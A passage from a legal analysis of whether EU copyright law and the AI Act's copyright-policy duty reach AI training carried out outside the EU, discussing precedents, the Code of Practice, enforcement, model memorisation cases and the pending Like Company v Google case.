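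Rosati instead looks for precedents. Under the Phonograms Convention, a treaty on sound recordings, states must let producers stop the import of copies made without their consent. She points out that this applies even if the country where the copying took place did not require their consent. International copyright law therefore already has a rule under which producers can stop the import of copies that were lawfully made abroad.

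She also cites cases about the internet. In *TuneIn*, the English Court of Appeal held that an online platform infringed copyright by giving British users access to radio stations that had no licence for the United Kingdom. The EU's Court of Justice has applied EU copyright rules where the effects of an infringement reach the EU, wherever the servers are.

The most important case for Rosati's argument is *Mircom*. Users of file-sharing networks exchange small pieces of a file, and a single piece may be useless by itself. The Court looked at the intended result, that users could obtain the complete work, and treated the exchange of pieces as making the work available. Rosati reasons by analogy that EU law may also apply to training copies, because they serve a model that people use in the EU.

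Her conclusion refers only to "EU law", so it is not entirely clear which law she means. Quintais reads her as arguing for applying EU copyright rules to foreign training. But her argument ends a discussion of Article 53(1)(c), so she may be defending the AI Act's duty without claiming that the Japanese provider infringes copyright.

The analogy with *TuneIn* and *Mircom* fails as an argument for extending copyright. In *TuneIn*, British listeners heard the broadcasts, and in *Mircom*, users obtained the whole work, but someone in Munich who asks a Japanese chatbot for a recipe normally receives no protected work. The court in *Mircom* also joined many pieces into one act of making a work available. Rosati would have to join two different acts, copying a work in Japan and offering a model in Europe, and Quintais rejects that step. The Phonograms Convention is a closer precedent, but it concerns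 the import of copies, and in Peukert's view a model contains none.

The functional test would also reach far beyond AI. A historian in Tokyo might photocopy hundreds of articles, as Japanese law allows, and then write a book that sells in Germany. Because the photocopies were essential to the book, the functional test seems to imply that German copyright law would govern them as soon as the book reached a shop in Berlin, which would be a strange result.

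Rosati's precedents give stronger support to the market condition. They show that a state may attach consequences to events abroad when something reaches its own territory, and that copyright lawyers have worked with such rules for some time. The precedents support the market condition even though the training copies stay in Japan, because the condition does not require anyone to classify those copies as infringements.

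### One legal order, two kinds of law

In his Kraków lecture of April 2026, Peukert asked how far the AI Act should influence the interpretation of copyright law. He started from the view that the two are different, which would suggest no influence, but then gave reasons for some: their scope overlaps, the AI Act refers expressly to copyright, and both seek a fair balance between strong copyright protection and innovative AI.

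Peukert also argues on constitutional grounds that when a copyright provision is unclear, courts should prefer an interpretation that fits the AI Act. He cites Article 7 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires the Union to ensure consistency between its policies. He also cites *Commission v Poland*, a December 2025 judgment in which the Court of Justice referred to the courts' task of securing the unity and consistency of EU law.

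Peukert applies this to four disputes. He concludes that AI training can qualify as TDM, since the AI Act requires developers to respect the TDM exception's opt-outs. In his view, only technical protocols that crawlers can read count as machine-readable opt-outs, which matches the Code of Practice. He also argues that a model is not an infringing copy of its training material, because the AI Act allows providers to market models trained on unlicensed content. Finally, he thinks providers should be liable for infringing outputs only if they fail to take adequate precautions, as the Code also suggests.

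Some of these conclusions are better supported than others. The first has a firm basis in Article 53(1)(c), which would make little sense if training could never fall under the exception. The second and fourth rely on a voluntary code, whose copyright chapter Peukert helped to draft. The code may offer a sensible solution, but it is weak evidence of what the legislature meant by a directive adopted in 2019.

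Two recitals of the AI Act also weigh against giving it too much influence on copyright law. Quintais notes that under recital 108 the Act leaves the enforcement of copyright unchanged, and that under recital 109 compliance with the Act does not override copyright law. Peukert can reply that a court does not override a rule by choosing between two plausible meanings of it. Quintais also expects some influence of this kind. If a provider's crawler ignores a standard opt-out format in the Code, he thinks a national court might also find that the provider failed to respect the opt-out under copyright law. The provider could then lose the TDM exception and face infringement claims.

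### Whether consistency extends copyright to Japan

All four of Peukert's conclusions favour AI providers. He ended the lecture by asking whether recital 106 can bring copying in third countries under EU copyright law, and the answer could favour rightsholders. He had raised the same question in Tokyo three weeks earlier, and he left it open both times.

There is a respectable case that the broad reading conflicts with international copyright principles. It looks inconsistent for the EU to keep a model off its market because of copying that its own copyright law does not prohibit. But Peukert uses recital 105 to show that training can be text and data mining, and the wording of recital 106 is at least as clear. It would be selective to rely on the recitals that help providers and ignore the one that does not.

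But consistent interpretation needs a provision with more than one possible meaning, such as the term "machine-readable" or the definition of TDM. The territorial limit of copyright is a principle underlying the international copyright system, not an ambiguous word in a directive, and the EU cannot change that system alone by reading its own laws together. In addition, an article of the AI Act supports Recital 105, whereas no article applies copyright law to foreign copying.

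The recital's third sentence says that providers should comply with "this obligation", which is the duty to have a copyright policy. Peukert makes this explicit on his slide by inserting the duty in square brackets. Even if a court gave the sentence full effect, it would extend the AI Act's duty to training in Japan without changing the scope of copyright. The two laws would still be consistent, because the duty is separate from the private right.

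The broad reading is also circular, because the AI Act and copyright law would each depend on the other for their scope. Article 53(1)(c) refers to copyright law to define what the provider must comply with, so on the minimalist reading, as Peukert described it in 2024, copyright law sets the territorial limits of the AI Act. A positive answer to his 2026 question would reverse this, and the AI Act would set the territorial limits of copyright law.

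On Peukert's own premises, then, the answer should probably be no. The practical consequences also support that answer. Suppose the Japanese provider copies a novel in 2026, as Japanese law allows, and decides two years later to offer its model in Europe. It would be unclear when the infringement took place, since the copying was lawful when it happened and the launch involves no new copy of the novel. The EU also could not easily object if other countries adopted the same rule. A Munich developer that followed every European opt-out could then have its training governed by Chinese copyright law as soon as it released the model in China.

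## How the duty is applied, and copies inside the model

A provider in Osaka that wants to sell in Europe has to decide, before lawyers agree on recital 106, which websites its crawler may copy and what to tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Code of Practice lets it make both decisions without first settling how far the duty reaches.

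### How the Code came about

Drafting of the Code of Practice began in July 2024 with a consultation of more than 400 AI providers, copyright holders, researchers and other organisations, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*. The Commission had independent experts write the code, and Peukert led the copyright group with Céline Castets-Renard, a legal scholar at the University of Ottawa. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, after three drafts.

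The experts were less independent than this suggests. According to the university's account, the Commission's influence "can hardly be overstated". The Commission's hierarchy saw every draft before it became public, and the Code could have no legal effect without the approval of the Commission and the member states. The final version came two months late, mainly because of coordination with the AI Office and other departments, including the one for copyright. Some parts of the Code may therefore not reflect Peukert's own view of the law.

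Companies also tried to influence the text. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* includes meetings with OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Getty Images and Alibaba. Only one entry mentions the territorial scope, and it is for a meeting with the Lisbon Council on 4 June 2025. The Lisbon Council is the think tank that published Quintais's policy brief the same month. Peukert did not record what either side argued, so there is no basis for linking the meeting to the final wording.

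### Five measures and one mention of territory

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter*, by Peukert and Castets-Renard, contains five measures. The first commits signatories to drawing up a copyright policy, in a single document, for all the general-purpose models they place on the EU market, and to assigning responsibility for the policy within the company.

The second and third measures concern web crawling. Signatories may not circumvent paywalls or similar barriers, and they must exclude websites that courts or authorities in the European Economic Area recognise as persistent commercial infringers. Their crawlers must follow robots.txt and other machine-readable opt-outs that a standards body has adopted, or that are technically workable, widely used and generally agreed in talks at EU level.

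Under the fourth measure, signatories must take proportionate technical precautions against outputs that infringe copyright in the training material, and must prohibit infringing uses in their terms. For open-source models, a warning in the documentation is enough. Under the fifth, they designate a contact point and handle complaints from rightsholders.

None of these measures applies only to conduct in the EU. If the Osaka provider signs the Code, its crawler has to follow robots.txt on a Japanese news site just as it would on a German one. The rule on piracy sites depends on who has found the site to infringe, not on where its server is, so a site that only a Japanese court has found to infringe would not be covered. Peukert's lex scraping test does not appear in the Code.

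Under the one territorial passage, which comes before the measures, signatories must check their policy against national copyright law before they carry out any copyright-relevant act "in the territory of the relevant Member State", because they may otherwise be liable for infringement. This is ordinary territoriality, but it also gives a practical answer to Peukert's question of whether a provider needs one policy or 27. The provider writes one policy and checks it against the law of each member state where it copies works. A provider that copies only in Japan doesn't need to check its policy against any member state's law for its training.

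A minimalist could find some support in the Code. The stated purpose of the third measure is to help signatories comply with opt-outs "expressed pursuant to Article 4(3)", the same words that cause the dispute about the AI Act. This argument is weak for robots.txt, since signatories promise without qualification to use crawlers that follow it. For other formats, the promise includes the reference to Article 4(3). The Osaka provider could therefore argue more persuasively that it need not respect a reservation in the metadata of a picture on a Japanese website.

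Quintais saw a kind of voluntary extraterritoriality in the first draft of November 2024. Companies that signed would accept European standards for their training abroad, and nobody would have to decide whether the AI Act already imposed them. The final text keeps this solution, at least for crawling.

How voluntary the Code is depends on what happens to companies that do not sign it. Twenty-six providers had signed by August 2025, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the AI Office mainly examines whether they keep to the Code. In his Tokyo slides, Peukert explains that a company that does not sign must report its own copyright measures to the AI Office and show why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and access.

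A Japanese company could use that report to argue that the duty does not cover its training, but it would then be asking the AI Office to accept the minimalist reading. Signing the Code avoids this argument, which may be a good reason to sign even for a company that believes it would win. However, following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a provider has met its duties under the AI Act, and it does not amount to compliance with copyright law.

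### Datasets that someone else scraped

The Code's crawling measures apply when a signatory uses crawlers or has someone use them on its behalf. Common Crawl scrapes the web independently, so the measures don't require a signatory that downloads its files to respect the opt-outs on the pages they contain. The Code leaves the use of such datasets to copyright law.

This changes little for a developer in Munich, because downloading the dataset creates copies in Germany, where the opt-outs still apply. The provider in Osaka can download the same files, including pages from Frankfurt, without breaking its commitments on crawling or infringing EU copyright. On the maximalist reading, the duty in Article 53(1)(c) would still apply to the provider because it is not limited to crawling, and the AI Office could ask how the provider dealt with the opt-outs. But the Code contains no standard that the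 provider or the AI Office could use to answer that question.

LAION differs slightly from Common Crawl because a developer who wants to train on the pictures it links to must fetch them from the original websites. The software that does this arguably counts as a crawler, in which case the signatory must follow robots.txt when fetching them. A signatory using Common Crawl doesn't visit the websites again, so it has no similar opportunity to follow robots.txt.

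Rightsholders can at least find out about some of these datasets, because Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training content. According to Peukert's slides, the official template requires providers to list the large public datasets they used, the top 10% of the domains they crawled, and the opt-out protocols their crawler respected. A photographer may learn from the summary that a model was trained on Common Crawl, but not whether the provider removed her pictures.

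### Enforcement against a provider abroad

Article 54 of the AI Act requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the Union before they place a general-purpose model on the market. This gives the AI Office someone to contact. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the model poses systemic risk, but the copyright duty still applies to them. A Japanese laboratory that posts a free and open-source model online may therefore owe the copyright duty without having a representative in the EU.

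If a provider does not comply, the Commission can request under Article 93 that it take corrective measures, or that it restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that acted intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied only since 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

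Access to the EU market is the Commission's main leverage over a company with no assets in Europe. A provider can change its crawler quickly, but removing the influence of millions of works from a finished model may require retraining it. Since the duty concerns the provider's policy, the Commission would have good reason to demand better procedures for the next model before withdrawing the current one from the market.

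Private claims would put more pressure on providers. The Wolters Kluwer commentary argues for them under German tort law, presumably based on section 823(2) of the Civil Code, which gives damages to people harmed by the breach of a law meant to protect them. Article 53(1)(c) expressly mentions rightsholders' reservations, which suggests that it is meant to protect rightsholders. Recital 106 is evidence against this reading, since the level playing field it describes protects competing providers.

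If German courts accepted such claims and also adopted the maximalist reading, a novelist could sue the Osaka provider over its training even though the provider had infringed no European copyright. In practice, there would then be much less difference between a condition for market access and an extension of copyright. The Munich court did not apply the AI Act's duty in its judgment against Suno, so that judgment gives no guidance on this question.

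### Whether a model contains copies

If a model contained a copy of a work, the rightsholder would not need to rely on the AI Act or its recital 106, because copying the model onto a server in Frankfurt would reproduce the work in Germany.

Training a language model adjusts its parameters, a very large set of numbers from which the model calculates its answers, but does not store the training texts as files. A model can still sometimes reproduce a training text almost word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Lawyers disagree about whether the parameters then contain a copy in the legal sense.

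In 2025, two courts of first instance disagreed on whether a model's parameters contain copies of works it was trained on. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case brought by the German collecting society for music over song lyrics, the Munich I Regional Court held that they do. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion, the High Court in London found that the model's weights, another word for its parameters, "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of learned patterns, according to Mondaq's *AI Legal Watch* (2025).

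The English case is particularly relevant to training abroad because, under the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. This rule covers goods made lawfully elsewhere, much like the American import rule for patented processes. Foreign training therefore did not in itself defeat Getty's claim about the model, which failed because the model was not a copy.

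Peukert agrees with the London court. His technical reason, given in his slides, is that training data are not "stored" in a model but only represented in its parameters. His legal reason is the argument from consistency with the AI Act.

The technical reason alone does not show that a model contains no copies. Article 2 of Directive 2001/29 covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", and a compressed music file is also a set of numbers from which a machine reconstructs a song. If a simple prompt reliably produces a song's complete lyrics, it seems artificial to deny that the model contains them merely because nobody can locate them in it. Peukert's position is much more convincing for works that no one can extract from the model, which probably make up the great majority of a large model's training data.

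Even if the Munich court is right, the claimant has to identify an act in the EU. This is easy if customers in Germany download the model or the provider installs it on a German server. It is harder if the model stays in Osaka and Europeans use it over the internet, because the memorised copy never leaves Japan and users receive only the answers. The claimant could sue over an answer that repeats the lyrics, but that claim would not depend on whether the parameters contain a copy.

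Peukert's answer makes the AI Act more important for models trained abroad, because it leaves rightsholders with copyright claims only against particular outputs. Article 53(1)(c) is then the main way EU law can influence which works the Osaka provider uses for training. If the minimalist reading is also correct, Article 53(1)(c) doesn't influence that choice either.

The Munich view would reduce this dependence on the AI Act but not end it. It helps a songwriter whose lyrics the model has memorised. But if a provider ignored a novelist's opt-out and nobody can extract the novel from the model, the novelist would have no claim about the model and would still need the AI Act.

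### *Like Company v Google*

The EU's Court of Justice could have clarified some of these questions in *Like Company v Google*, its first case on generative AI. A Hungarian operator of news portals claims that Google used its articles to train the models behind the chatbot Gemini and reproduced them in answers. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the operator relies on the separate right of press publishers, not on copyright in the articles.

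Guadamuz (2026) reports in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* that Google argued at the hearing that Hungarian law could not reach the place of training. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He recommends that the Court declare the training questions inadmissible because he considers them hypothetical, as there is no evidence that Google trained its models on these articles. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary in *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he adds that the TDM exception generally permits training. This view supports Peukert on one of his disagreements with Schack.

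Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also discusses whether EU law can protect works against training outside the Union and whether the trained model involves a reproduction. But both discussions are in the hypothetical part of his opinion, where he reserves the right to refine his views in later cases. If the judges follow his advice on admissibility, they will decide the case without answering either question.

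Szpunar treats chatbot answers differently. Gemini can retrieve news articles from the web while it prepares an answer, and he concludes that the press publishers' right can apply to this use without violating territoriality. In his view, an answer may infringe the right if it reuses an article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. He considers the provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. This is close to Peukert's proposal to hold providers liable for outputs only if their precautions are inadequate, whereas the Munich court held OpenAI fully liable.

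AFP's *la justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026) reports that the judgment should come within about six months and that the Court usually follows its advocates general.

### Proposals for reform

The European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI in 2026, but such resolutions do not change the law, so it cannot settle the territorial question. Its proposals, as Peukert presents them, respond mainly to two other problems: rightsholders cannot see what providers trained on, and they receive no payment for it.

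The European Parliament proposes a rebuttable presumption that a provider has used the relevant works if it is not fully transparent. A novelist suing a developer in Munich currently has to prove that the developer copied her book, so the presumption would help her. If she sued a provider that trained its model in Osaka, the presumption would establish only that the provider copied her book in Japan, and her claim under German copyright would still fail.

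For the second, the Parliament suggests collective licences for each sector, which would also cover rightsholders outside collecting societies unless they opt out. Only providers that need permission would benefit from such a licence, and under territoriality the Osaka provider does not need a European licence for its training.

Peukert also lists a statutory claim to remuneration among the reform proposals. Its effect on foreign training would depend on what triggers payment. If payment were due for copying in the EU, a provider could avoid it by training in Japan. The legislature could instead require payment from anyone who offers a model on the EU market. A court would then not need to decide which country's copyright law governed the training.
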